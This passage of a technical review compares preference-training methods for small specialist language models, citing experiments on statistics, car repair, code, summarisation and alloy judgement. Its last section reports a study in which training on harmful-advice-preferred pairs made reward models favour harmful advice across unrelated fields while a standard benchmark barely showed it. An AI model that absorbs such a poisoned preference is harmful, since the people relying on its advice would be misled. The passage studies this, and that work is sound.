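The questions and the rubric are a likely cause of the low scores. Under the rubric, graders score what an answer "embodies or advocates", and they give a high mark only if the theme is an explicit and significant part of the answer. One test question asks how to manage screen time without feeling left out. A thoroughly Stoic reply can discuss self-control and why missing social events doesn't matter without mentioning justice for all mankind. If most questions are like this, a low score may only mean that the answer stayed on topic.

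Scores for social duty also correlate more weakly with the other seven criteria (0.23 to 0.40) than those seven do with one another (0.57 to 0.82). When a model becomes more Stoic in general, its social duty score hardly changes. This would be expected if the score depended mainly on the question, but a gap in the models' knowledge could produce the same pattern.

The training passages may also have contributed. Seneca and Epictetus both wrote about what people owe each other, but Khan and colleagues don't report how many of the 300 passages discuss this. The corpus leaves out Marcus Aurelius, who often wrote about it.

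Qwen's score rose with training, to 2.00 with ORPO and 2.19 with AlphaPO, so training can reduce the weakness in that model. Llama's stayed between 1.39 and 1.48, which fits the paper's explanation better. One could ask both untrained models directly what a Stoic owes to strangers, and a good answer would show that the model has the concept. The graders could also score genuine Stoic passages as answers to the test questions. If even passages from Seneca scored low, that would show that the test rarely calls for the concept.

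### Statistics: a small gain and a larger loss

Zeng and Huang (2026) compared several ways to turn two versions of Llama-3.2-3B into a statistics specialist in *StatLLaMA*. The base version has only been pretrained, while Meta has also trained the Instruct version to follow instructions. They tested the models on 287 multiple-choice questions for Advanced Placement (AP) Statistics, a college-level course in American high schools, plus 1,319 school maths problems and 2,357 school science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with each stage added to the ones above it.

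| Stage | Statistics | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.1 | 29.9 | 42.2 |
| + continued pretraining on statistics | 26.1 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| + SFT | 26.1 | 33.9 | 43.5 |
| + DPO | 26.5 | 27.9 | 43.3 |
| Instruct model | 37.6 | 64.4 | 43.6 |
| + SFT | 41.1 | 54.6 | 40.6 |
| + DPO | 41.5 | 59.0 | 41.8 |
| + light tuning on forum questions and definitions | 41.5 | 58.8 | 40.6 |

No training stage taught the base model to answer the statistics questions, on which guessing would score 20%. Adding 115,000 general instruction examples after continued pretraining didn't help either. The Instruct model, with no specialist training, did better than every version built on the base model.

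The finished specialist, StatLLaMA, answered 11 more statistics questions correctly than the Instruct model it started from, but 74 fewer maths problems. The statistics gain is small enough to be chance, especially since Zeng and Huang used the same questions to pick the best of many versions. The maths loss is very unlikely to be chance, and it occurred even though the SFT data included 7,473 school maths problems of the same kind.

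Even the small gain may not reflect knowledge of statistics. After one pass of SFT on only the school maths problems, the model answered 6 more statistics questions correctly than the Instruct model, compared with 3 more after one pass on only statistics material. These differences are too small to rank the two datasets, but they suggest that practice in answering questions could account for much of the improvement.

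For the DPO stage, Gemini wrote 2,382 pairs on statistics, in which the rejected answers were plausible but contained subtle mistakes or unclear reasoning. Zeng and Huang combined these with 2,393 maths pairs from a public dataset. DPO raised the number of correct statistics answers from 118 to 119 and the number of correct maths answers by 58. It mainly reversed some of the damage from SFT, much as it did for the models that read dental notes. The maths pairs may explain most of this recovery, and a run with only the statistics pairs would test this.

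The effect of DPO depended on the starting model. Zeng and Huang applied it to three SFT versions of the Instruct model. It raised the maths scores of the two weaker versions from 53.6% to 57.2% and from 54.6% to 59.0%, but lowered the strongest version's score slightly, from 58.5% to 57.9%. In both pipelines that began with the base model, DPO lowered the maths score, by 6 and 9 points. Zeng and Huang think a model that understands instructions poorly can't identify what makes one answer better than the other.

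Zeng and Huang also tried GRPO, the reinforcement learning method common among the newer judge models. On one SFT version, three settings each added one or two correct statistics answers but lowered the maths score by 1 to 5 points, and one also cut the science score from 40.4% to 35.3%. They conclude that GRPO is too sensitive to its settings and to the data mix.

The choice of questions may be part of the problem, because that SFT version had already trained on the answers to the same statistics and maths questions. A model learns nothing through GRPO from questions it always gets right, so this one may have learned only from the few, unrepresentative questions that remained. GRPO slightly improved all three scores for another SFT version, which had not trained on either set.

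The comparison with DPO is also less clear than it looks, because DPO's best results came from SFT versions on which Zeng and Huang never tried GRPO. On the one version they trained with both methods, DPO did less damage than GRPO but added only one correct statistics answer.

### Car repair: what each stage contributed

In *StatLLaMA*, the effects of the training stages are hard to separate because the data changes between versions. Kumar, Amin and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*. They trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B to help car mechanics find and repair faults, and called the result DiagnosticSLM. Their main test had 876 multiple-choice questions from practice material for an American mechanics' certificate.

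The continued pretraining used 206 million tokens about cars. Kumar and colleagues searched the web for phrases from repair manuals, filtered the pages, and had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 remove irrelevant text and add technical detail. For SFT, they combined 52,000 general instruction examples with about 20,000 car examples written by GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without each kind of car material.

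| SFT data | No car pretraining | Car pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| General examples only | 30.7 | 37.8 |
| General and car examples | 38.2 | 44.4 |

Pretraining on car text added 6 to 7 points and the car examples in SFT added 7 to 8, so the two contributed about equally. Their combined gain is slightly smaller than the sum of the separate gains, although Kumar and colleagues describe them as working synergistically.

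DPO then raised the score from 44.4% to 45.3%, or 8 more correct answers, which is well within chance. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of general questions in which GPT-4 scored answers from several models for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Nothing in the set was specific to car repair. A domain model's DPO stage can therefore contain no domain knowledge, so knowing that a model was trained with DPO is little help in working out where its expertise came from. Kumar and colleagues plan to repeat the step with pairs about cars.

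Pretraining on car text without SFT produced the worst score, 23.5%, below the base model's 27.1%. The model chose option C for 868 of the 876 questions. It may have learned a lot about cars, but the test couldn't measure this because the model no longer answered multiple-choice questions properly. Something similar may have happened in Zeng and Huang's experiment, where the base model got exactly 75 statistics questions right at each of the first three stages. If so, the flat scores don't prove that the model learned nothing from continued pretraining.

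The finished car model still had a milder form of this problem. It chose option D 76 times, but D was correct 185 times, so it got at least 109 of those questions wrong. Shuffling the options and averaging the results could correct some of these errors without more training.

DiagnosticSLM scored well above Meta's Instruct version of the same model (36.5%) and about the same as the general-purpose Gemma 2 at 9 billion parameters (45.2%). Llama 3.1 at 8 billion scored slightly higher than both, at 46.9%. Kumar and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 25% over other open models, which corresponds to 9 percentage points over Qwen2.5-3B. They tested no closed models because they wanted a system that customers could run on their own machines.

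A better starting model would have closed most of the gap by itself. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters and no special training on cars, scored 43.8% on the multiple-choice questions. However, its score fell to 23.4% when it had to write out its answers. DiagnosticSLM scored 38.3% in that format, the best of the six small models tested, so the specialist training provided something that a good general model lacked. Kumar and colleagues didn't apply their method to Phi. They did try it on two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, but continued pretraining and SFT made both worse at the car questions.

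### Moving to a different domain

General preference pairs did no harm to the car model, but pairs from one specialism may not help much in another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, using several training methods and two base models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In their main experiment, they trained models to summarise informal Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summaries to human-written reference summaries.

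| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT, then DPO, on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO, on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| SFT on a larger model's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| SFT, then DPO, on the same news summaries | 95.8% | 78.5% |

DPO improved the news summaries by 22 points over SFT alone, and the DPO and GRPO models did almost equally well on news. The DPO model did 32 points worse on news than on Reddit, while the GRPO model did only 4 points worse, mainly because GRPO hardly improved the Reddit summaries. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO specialises too much in its training domain. The figures show that much of DPO's benefit stays there, but not that DPO made the model worse elsewhere.

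Training on material from the new domain helped much more than changing the method. A larger model's news summaries served as the chosen answers, and the original human-written summaries served as the rejected ones. SFT on the new summaries achieved 83.4%, and adding DPO lowered this to 78.5%. When the larger model summarized Reddit posts instead, SFT and DPO reached only 62.9% on news, so most of the improvement came from the news material rather than the quality of the larger model's writing.

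A tenth of this data worked almost as well, reaching 77.1% after DPO. Someone adapting an alloy model to a new class of materials might therefore need only a modest number of new judgements. But summarising news is mostly a matter of style, and a model could need more examples to learn new rules about materials.

Training on the larger model's summaries also made the student's writing very repetitive. Its summaries of articles about food, a Greek island and football all began with "The article discusses". About 10% of its summaries followed the same full template, compared with 0.2% for models trained on Reddit. This repetition matters little for a model that returns a score and a short reason, but it would spoil one meant to sound like Seneca.

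Some problems with transfer don't appear in the scores. In another experiment, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on answers from a forum for engineers and tested them on cooking questions, and the scores hardly dropped. When asked whether vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour, the DPO model answered that they absorb fat that could otherwise smoke or catch fire. When the judge was told to penalise answers in the wrong field's style, this model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while the win rate of a model trained with DPO on cooking material rose from 75.5% to 79.0%.

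## What the rejected answer contributes

DPO trains on both chosen and rejected answers, so a gain after DPO doesn't prove that the rejected answers helped. To find out whether they do, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, held the chosen answers fixed and changed only the source of the rejected ones. Their students were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, so most are larger than the small models discussed so far. They trained each student with SFT on GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 programming problems, then with DPO on 24,248 other problems. The chosen answer was always a GPT-4o solution that passed automatic tests, and the rejected answer always failed at least one.

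The rejected answers came from the student, before or after SFT, or from a smaller model with no extra training. As a control, Cai and colleagues continued SFT on the same chosen answers. The table shows the percentage of correct solutions to 5,000 new problems, averaged over four attempts, with smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Student | SFT | More SFT | DPO against own answers from before SFT | DPO against own answers from after SFT | DPO against smaller models' answers |
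|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 66.7–67.5 |

Every smaller model supplied better rejected answers than the student. Training with rejected answers from the best smaller model beat continued SFT by 1.0 to 2.5 points, which is the gain from having rejected answers at all. For the three smaller students, training against their own mistakes was worse than using no rejected answers. The size of the smaller model hardly mattered, and the one that needed the least computation used about 1% of what the 72-billion-parameter student would have used to write its own rejected answers.

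Much of the harm from using a student's own mistakes as rejected answers appears only when the student samples its answers at random. After DPO with its own post-SFT answers as the rejected ones, the 14-billion-parameter student solved 63.3% of problems when it always picked the most likely token, but 58.2% when it sampled. With rejected answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64.3% and 62.6%. Perhaps DPO lowered the probability of text the student would normally write and spread that probability over many worse alternatives. If so, making the sampling less random would reduce the advantage of using smaller models' answers.

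The results in mathematics were similar but weaker. On 500 competition problems, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 82.1% after continued SFT, 81.3% and 80.9% with its own rejected answers, and 82.0–83.2% with rejected answers from smaller Qwen models. With those from Llama models, it scored up to 84.6%. The 72-billion-parameter student did as well with its own rejected answers (91.8%) as with those from several smaller models (91.5–92.7%).

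### What makes a wrong answer useful

The 14-billion-parameter student scored higher on the programming problems as more of the rejected answers came from Llama-3.2-1B and fewer from the student itself before SFT. With Llama-3.2-1B supplying 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of them, the student scored 59.73%, 61.58%, 62.04%, 62.67% and 63.28%. About half the gain came with the first increase, to 25%.

Cai and colleagues then damaged the smaller models' answers to see which parts mattered. They paired each answer with a different problem, renamed its main function to match, and checked that it failed that problem's tests. In another version, they also shuffled the code's tokens, so the text kept the vocabulary of a program but was no longer a program. Finally, they replaced the answers with gibberish of the same length.

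| Student | More SFT | Gibberish | Shuffled code | Answer to another problem | Answer to the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

More than half of DPO's gain over continued SFT remained when the rejected answer came from another problem, so much of the gain did not depend on showing the student what was wrong with a particular solution. Even shuffled code beat gibberish as the rejected answer by 0.5 to 0.7 points at every size. It is unclear what the student learns from shuffled code, but it may learn to avoid general habits of weaker programmers, such as using certain functions or writing needless extra lines.

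The researchers also tested whether a rejected answer works better when the student is unlikely to write it. They took eight wrong answers per problem from one model, scored each by its average log-probability per token under the student after SFT, and built one dataset that favoured unlikely answers and another that favoured likely ones. Within each problem, the selected answers passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. With answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the 14-billion-parameter student reached 63.14% with the unlikely ones and 61.88% with the likely ones. With the other four sources, the unlikely answers also did better, by 0.5 to 0.6 points.

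Likelihood can't explain most of the smaller models' advantage, though, so some other property of the student's own mistakes must account for it. The unlikely answers selected from the student's own pool had the same average log-probability as random answers from the 3-billion-parameter model, −0.363 per token. Yet they produced a score of 59.9%, against 62.9% for the smaller model's answers.

### Net transfer

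Cai and colleagues offer a theory of what that property might be. They describe each answer by a list of features. In their theory, DPO moves the student along the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' features near the start of training. A rejected answer is useful if this improves performance more than using a comparison answer in its place, such as neutral text. The difference in improvement is the rejected answer's transfer score, k, which is negative if the comparison answer would have been better.

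Suppose the task is to write a program that returns the largest number in a list. If the rejected program returns the smallest number, DPO strengthens the choice of the largest. Another wrong program returns the largest number, except that it returns zero when every number is negative. When this near miss is the rejected answer, DPO corrects only the error on negative lists, because the step of choosing the largest number appears in both answers and cancels out. If that step matters more for performance, the near miss may be a less useful rejected answer than neutral text.

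For a whole source of rejected answers, the central quantity is the net transfer,

κ = a(1 − 2c),

where a is the average size of k, ignoring its sign, and c is the share of that total that comes from negative scores. Say the gross error has k = 0.8 and the near miss has k = −0.2. A source that produces equal numbers of both has a = 0.5, c = 0.2 and κ = 0.3. If nine in ten answers are near misses, a is 0.26, c is 0.69 and κ is −0.10, so this source is worse than neutral text. The net transfer of a mixture is the weighted average of its sources' values, which is why Cai and colleagues ran the mixing experiment.

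They prove that a source with positive net transfer improves performance if training is short enough, because the error in their approximation grows with the square of the total step size while the gain grows only in proportion to it. The theory fits the finding that a well-trained student's near misses make poor rejected answers. But a developer can't use it to choose a source in advance, because nobody can measure a and c directly.

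### When the chosen answer also becomes less likely

DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer, an effect called likelihood displacement. This is most likely when the chosen and rejected answers are similar. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced the effect by training the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

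A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 85%, "Never" 10% and "Yes" 5%, and one internal setting controls how positive its answer is. Raising the setting by one unit adds 2 to the score of "Yes", subtracts 2 from "No" and subtracts 3 from "Never". The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the new probabilities are 24% for "No", 1% for "Never" and 75% for "Yes". This change improves the DPO objective because "No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times.

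The usual remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss:

L = L_DPO − α log π(y_w | x).

With β = 0.1, the change in the example lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.644. It also raises −log π("No") from 0.16 to 1.45, so if α is above about 0.04, the change raises the total loss and training discourages it. Con-J's SFT term was far too small to have this effect.

Displacement can make a model worse at what it is being trained to do. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowered the probability of the preferred one. Adding an SFT term prevented the fall, but the refusal rate was higher still when they instead trained on only the 5% of pairs whose two answers had the most distinct internal representations in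 the model.

Displacement did no visible harm in the programming experiments. The 14-billion-parameter student's chosen answers lost probability with every Qwen source of rejected answers that Cai and colleagues tested. They lost more when the rejected answers came from the 3-billion-parameter model, which was the best Qwen source, than when they came from the student itself. There are many correct ways to write a program, so the lost probability may have gone to other correct solutions.

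### Weak pairs and close pairs

Geng and colleagues explain their success with pairs of weak answers by the delta learning hypothesis: a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, even if neither is very good. In their largest test, they started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. The chosen answers came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter version. Training on these pairs with DPO raised the average to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 the same model reached when trained on a standard dataset, which was built using much larger models and GPT-4o's ratings.

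Geng and colleagues then paired Qwen models of seven sizes in all 21 combinations, always choosing the larger model's answer. The gains grew as the difference in quality between the answers increased to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. In two cases that matter for MaterEval, DPO left the student worse than before. The chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Both the chosen and rejected answers became less likely during training. The researchers suspect that DPO taught the student to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

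*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answer limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the rejected answer worse helps little once the two are different enough. This is compatible with the levelling-off that Geng and colleagues found, but harder to reconcile with their success using weak chosen answers. Perhaps chosen answers need only be about as good as the student's own, since answers from a model much weaker than the student produced smaller gains.

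How the chosen and rejected answers differ in their reasoning may matter more than how they differ in the final answer. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model solve maths problems and used its solutions to train an 8-billion-parameter one. Training the larger model to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones raised its accuracy from 71.1% to 73.0%, but every other combination also helped a little, including preferring incorrect solutions over correct ones. In a separate test with stronger and weaker models, they ranked pairs by how much better each step followed from the last in the chosen solution than in the rejected one. Training on the top 5,000 pairs worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

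Pairs whose answers differ very little in quality can still be useful for SFT. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided a public chat dataset by the difference between the two answers' ratings and found that DPO worked worst on the closest pairs. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the clearer pairs first, then SFT on the chosen answers of the closest 7,387 pairs. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but on a harder chat benchmark the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Using SFT for about half the pairs lowered the adjusted win rate to 3.8%, so SFT seems best reserved for the closest ones.

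### What this predicts for alloy judgements

MaterEval's blind guesses come from a strong teacher, so they are fluent and discuss many of the same descriptors as the informed judgements. The pairs therefore resemble the two combinations that made Geng and colleagues' student worse. Yet DPO removed about a third of the error that remained after SFT. One reason may be that SFT had already taught the student to write like the teacher. The two scores in a pair can also differ widely when the prose is similar, as GPT-5's did in the corrosion case. Yu and colleagues tested only alloy judgement, so they would have missed any damage to the students' general abilities.

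Many of the pairs probably contain almost no difference in judgement. If GPT-5's errors without the rules (15.4 points, root-mean-square) follow a bell curve centred on zero, about a quarter of its scores were within 5 points of the reference, which is about how much two runs of GPT-5 with the rules differ on average. DPO can teach a better argument or just a different style from such a pair, but not a better score. The work on close pairs suggests using the answers written with the rules in these pairs for SFT and leaving out those written without them.

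Cai and colleagues' results suggest getting the blind guesses from a small untrained model instead. This would cost less and increase the contrast, since the untrained small models' scores were further from the reference than GPT-5's. But small models sometimes ignore the required output format, and DPO might then mostly reinforce the format SFT already taught, so the pipeline should discard malformed answers.

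Results from code may not carry over to judgement. A program that fails its tests is wrong, but an unusual judgement of an alloy may be right, like the untrained Hunyuan's point about rapid cooling. Favouring unlikely rejected answers could therefore teach the student to avoid sound arguments that its rule library omits. Displacement is also riskier for judgement, because the lost probability may go to a different score instead of another correct program.

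The finding that a student's own mistakes make poor rejected answers may not hold generally either. Con-J improved greatly when trained on chosen and rejected judgements that it had written itself. In the programming experiments, the student wrote the rejected answers but GPT-4o wrote the chosen ones, so DPO may have pushed the student away from its own way of writing as well as from its mistakes.

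Yu and colleagues could test much of this by keeping the informed judgements the same and pairing each with a blind guess about a different alloy. If the error still fell nearly as much, DPO would mainly be teaching the model general habits of rule-based assessment. If the gain disappeared, it would have depended on the contrast between two judgements of the same alloy.

### Feedback on every token

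Preference training may also help less as models get smaller. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* that DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a ten-point chat benchmark by 0.34 and a 1.8-billion-parameter model's by 0.07, but lowered a 500-million-parameter model's by 0.02. The 500-million-parameter model comes from a different generation than the 1.8-billion-parameter one, so size may not be the only cause. Yu and colleagues measured the effect of DPO only in their 7- and 8-billion-parameter students, so their results don't show whether it helped the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

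Gao and colleagues' alternative is to run DPO on a larger teacher and pass on what it learned. The student writes an answer, and at each position the method compares the teacher's probabilities for the next token, a, before and after its own DPO training:

A(a) = β log [ π_after(a) / π_before(a) ].

A token's advantage is log(π_after/π_before), where π_before and π_after are the teacher's probabilities for that token before and after DPO. If DPO doubled the probability, the advantage is +0.69, and if DPO halved it, the advantage is −0.69. Training shifts the student's probabilities towards tokens with a positive advantage, while an SFT term preserves the student's basic abilities. This method gives feedback on many possible tokens at every position, whereas a DPO pair gives one label for two whole answers.

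With Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher, the method raised Llama-3.2-1B's chat score from 3.34 after SFT to 3.88, while DPO reached 3.40. A version that first trained the student to imitate the teacher's probabilities on both chosen and rejected answers reached 4.02. This imitation stage worked better with the rejected answers than without them. But the average on a set of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rose only from 42.0 to about 43, so most of the gain was probably in how the model answers rather than in its knowledge.

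For expert judgement, one could compare the teacher with and without the rules in its prompt, instead of before and after DPO. The advantage would then show which tokens the rules make more likely, and the teacher would need no extra training. Gao and colleagues did not test this. The teacher would need to be open-weight, because the method uses probabilities for many possible tokens and not just the finished text. The method is also simplest if teacher and student share a vocabulary. The student would copy any mistakes in the rules.

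## When the knowledge base is wrong or incomplete

DPO trains a model to favor the chosen answers even when they are wrong. Yu and colleagues describe no expert check on MaterEval's rules, so one bad rule could affect thousands of chosen answers. The harm depends on the kind of mistake.

| Defect | Example | Likely effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| False rule or value | A table with wrongly copied mixing enthalpies | Repeats the error wherever the value matters |
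| Missing rule | A library with nothing on how rapid cooling affects an alloy | Learns to leave the point out |
| Rule used outside its range | A formula for stainless steel, applied to an alloy without chromium | Gives confident scores where the rule has no support |
| Conflicting rules | High entropy favours a single phase, but the VEC suggests a mixture | Copies the teacher's way of weighing them, or learns little if the teacher wavers |
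| Outdated rule | An early version of a formula that researchers later extended | Keeps the old version until someone retrains it |
| Sound rule misapplied by the teacher | An indicator of the brittle sigma phase, read as a sign of phase separation | Copies the misreading |

### Errors and conflicts in real alloy data

Wrong values can stay in use for years. *Corrections to binary enthalpies and elemental data in HEAPS software* (2026) fixed errors in HEAPS, a 2022 program for designing high-entropy alloys. Mixing enthalpies had been copied wrongly and element properties had shifted out of place, affecting about ten elements. Nothing suggests that MaterEval used these data, but if a pipeline did, the wrong descriptors in its prompt could lead the teacher to a wrong score even if it applied a correct rule perfectly.

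Correctly copied tables can also disagree. Many alloy designers use Ω, the average melting temperature times the mixing entropy, divided by the size of the mixing enthalpy. An Ω above 1.1 favours a single phase. *HEA-Bench* (2026), a paper on an open-source calculator, reports an Ω of about 38 for one alloy of cobalt, copper, iron, manganese and nickel. Changing the manganese enthalpies by 2 kilojoules per mole, which is within the disagreement between published tables, lowers Ω to between 8 and 15. The alloy passes the threshold either way, but a language model that treats a higher Ω as stronger evidence would give the figure of 38 far too much weight.

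Many of the standard rules are weak even when the inputs are right. The software developer dfieser tested them in *hea-bench* on a public collection of 7,784 alloys that laboratories had made and examined. A rule that predicts a single phase when the atoms are similar in size was right for 56.7% of the alloys it could score, and the Ω rule for 54.4%. Both predicted a single phase for nearly every alloy, and based on the published figures, always answering "single phase" would have been right about 53% of the time. The VEC rule, tested only on single-phase alloys, correctly identified 92% of the FCC alloys but 48% of the BCC ones. The sources gave conflicting structures for 100 alloys.

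An assessor who weighs several rules and considers the processing may do much better than any single rule. Still, MaterEval measures agreement with rule-based scores, and these results make it risky to treat that as a sign of agreement with experiments.

### The pitting-resistance number

MaterEval's corrosion case contains a rule used outside its range. With the rules in its prompt, GPT-5 gave Fe10Ni20Al27Mo26Cu18 a high score, partly because of a pitting-resistance number of 85.8. Pitting is a form of corrosion that breaks through a metal's thin protective film at small spots and then eats into the metal below. Nyby, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Electrochemical metrics for corrosion resistant alloys*, give this formula for the number, which metallurgists call PREN:

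PREN = %Cr + 3.3 × %Mo + 19.4 × %N.

The alloy's formula lists no chromium or nitrogen, so only the molybdenum term is left. That term is 3.3 × 26 = 85.8, the figure given in the case.

The units are probably wrong. PREN uses percentages by weight, while formulas for high-entropy alloys usually give percentages of atoms. Molybdenum atoms are heavy, so 26% of the atoms make up about 41% of the weight, which would give a PREN of about 135. Correcting the units would make the alloy look even better.

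The bigger problem is that the formula doesn't apply to this alloy. Researchers fitted it to alloys of iron, chromium and nickel, and Nyby and colleagues warn that it cannot be extrapolated to high-entropy alloys. The 3.3 is how much molybdenum helps relative to chromium in steels protected by a chromium-rich film. Even for steels, the formula's result is only a rough guide. *Duplex Steels Used in Building Structures and Their Resistance to Chloride Corrosion* gives values from 26 to above 45 for one family of stainless steels and recommends basing the final choice on corrosion tests.

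Measurements on two related alloys show how badly PREN can fail here. *Microstructures of FeCoNiMo and CrFeCoNiMo Alloys, and the Corrosion Properties* (Tsau, Tsai and Wang, 2022) reports tests on an alloy with equal numbers of iron, cobalt, nickel and molybdenum atoms, and on another that also contained chromium. The measurements below were made in salt water at 30 °C, and the PREN values are calculated from the compositions.

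| | Without chromium | With chromium |
|---|---|---|
| PREN, by weight | 117.5 | 114.7 |
| PREN, by atoms | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| Voltage at which protection ends | 0.10 | 1.21 |
| Current while protected (microamps per cm²) | 40 | 5.2 |
| Corrosion current with no applied voltage (microamps per cm²) | 31 | 15 |

The two alloys have nearly the same PREN, but the film on the one without chromium broke down at a much lower voltage. In that alloy, the regions richest in molybdenum also corroded the most, although by PREN they should be the most resistant.

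PREN therefore provides almost no support for GPT-5's high score, but the score also rested on other factors and could still be right. Yu and colleagues report no corrosion measurement for their alloy. More than a quarter of its atoms are aluminium, which forms its own protective film, and neither of the tested alloys contains aluminium.

The case is also incomplete, because corrosion resistance depends on the surroundings. Aluminium, for example, corrodes slowly in neutral water but dissolves in acids and alkalis. MaterEval's prompt template has no separate field for the liquid or its temperature, so it is unclear what the alloy is supposed to resist.

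It is also unclear whether the trained Qwen3-8B learned to rely on PREN, which does not appear in the published summary of its reasoning. Prompting it with the same alloy but different PREN values would show how much its answers depend on the number.

### Random and systematic errors

Preference training can tolerate many random mistakes in its labels. Suppose a fraction ε of a large set of similar pairs have the wrong answer marked as chosen, and the model can't tell which pairs these are. It then has to learn a single margin m for all of them, and the average DPO loss is

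L(m) = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when σ(m) = 1 − ε. The best margin is therefore

m = ln( (1 − ε) / ε ).

| Labels swapped at random | Best margin | Strength of the first training step, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 | 98% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 80% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 40% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |

Random label errors slow training and, unlike clean labels, limit how strongly the model learns to prefer the better answer. It still learns that preference as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. In a run as short as MaterEval's DPO phase, the slower training probably matters more than the limit. Several passes over a small dataset could also let the model memorise individual wrong labels, which this calculation ignores.

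Systematic errors don't cancel out the way random errors do. Suppose 10% of the alloys contain no chromium, and a bad rule mislabels all of them and no others. The error rate is the same as with 10% random errors, but the model can distinguish the mislabeled alloys by their lack of chromium. It therefore learns the wrong preference for them and the right one for the other 90%, and nothing in the data limits the margin in either case.

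A test built from the same rules could also give a worse model a higher score. A model that learned the bad rule perfectly would score 100% on it, although its true accuracy was 90%. If the errors in the training and test labels were random instead, a model that learned every preference correctly would score only about 90%. MaterEval's teacher-made reference scores have this weakness. Averaging six scores per alloy removes much of the random variation but none of the error from a shared rule.

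Rules that are false, outdated or applied outside their valid range usually cause systematic errors. Missing rules do too, since the teacher will tend to overlook the same point in every case. Conflicting rules can cause systematic or random errors. If the teacher always favours the same rule, the student fully learns that preference, but if it favours each rule half the time, the pairs cancel out and the student learns almost nothing about the conflict.

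### How far a wrong preference spreads

A systematic error can also affect judgements in fields absent from the training data. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained two reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the chosen answer was always the harmful one. In one example, a parent asks about a toddler's first seizure with a fever. The chosen answer advises against going to the emergency department, while the rejected one advises having the child seen that day.

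DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the training pairs, and the two answers in each pair were similar in length and in how cautiously they were worded. The test used 799 new pairs written by Claude Opus 4.8 and covering eight fields. Before training, neither reward model preferred the harmful answer in any of them. After training on medical pairs, the reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B preferred it in 86.0% of the pairs from the other seven fields, including law, sports and home repairs. After training on financial pairs, the figure was 97.3%.

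The effect was weaker on questions less like the training data. On eight open-ended prompts, such as what to do when bored, the same models preferred the harmful answer in 17% and 37% of pairs. This suggests they learned to favour bad advice rather than harm in general.

A standard test would probably have missed the problem. On RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark for reward models, the two Llama-based models lost only about 5 points overall and still outscored the unmodified Qwen-based one. Their safety scores fell by 7 and 11 points, which might have raised some suspicion but would not have suggested that the models now preferred harmful advice almost every time.

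Puri and Prakash also trained the ordinary language models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on the same data. A language model gives no reward score, so they counted how often it assigned the harmful answer a higher average log-probability per token. The table shows the percentage of all 799 pairs in which each model preferred the harmful answer, listing the result for medical training before the result for financial training.

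| Built on | Language model, before | SFT | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8 | 54.2, 56.1 | 66.8, 71.2 | 87.6, 97.6 |
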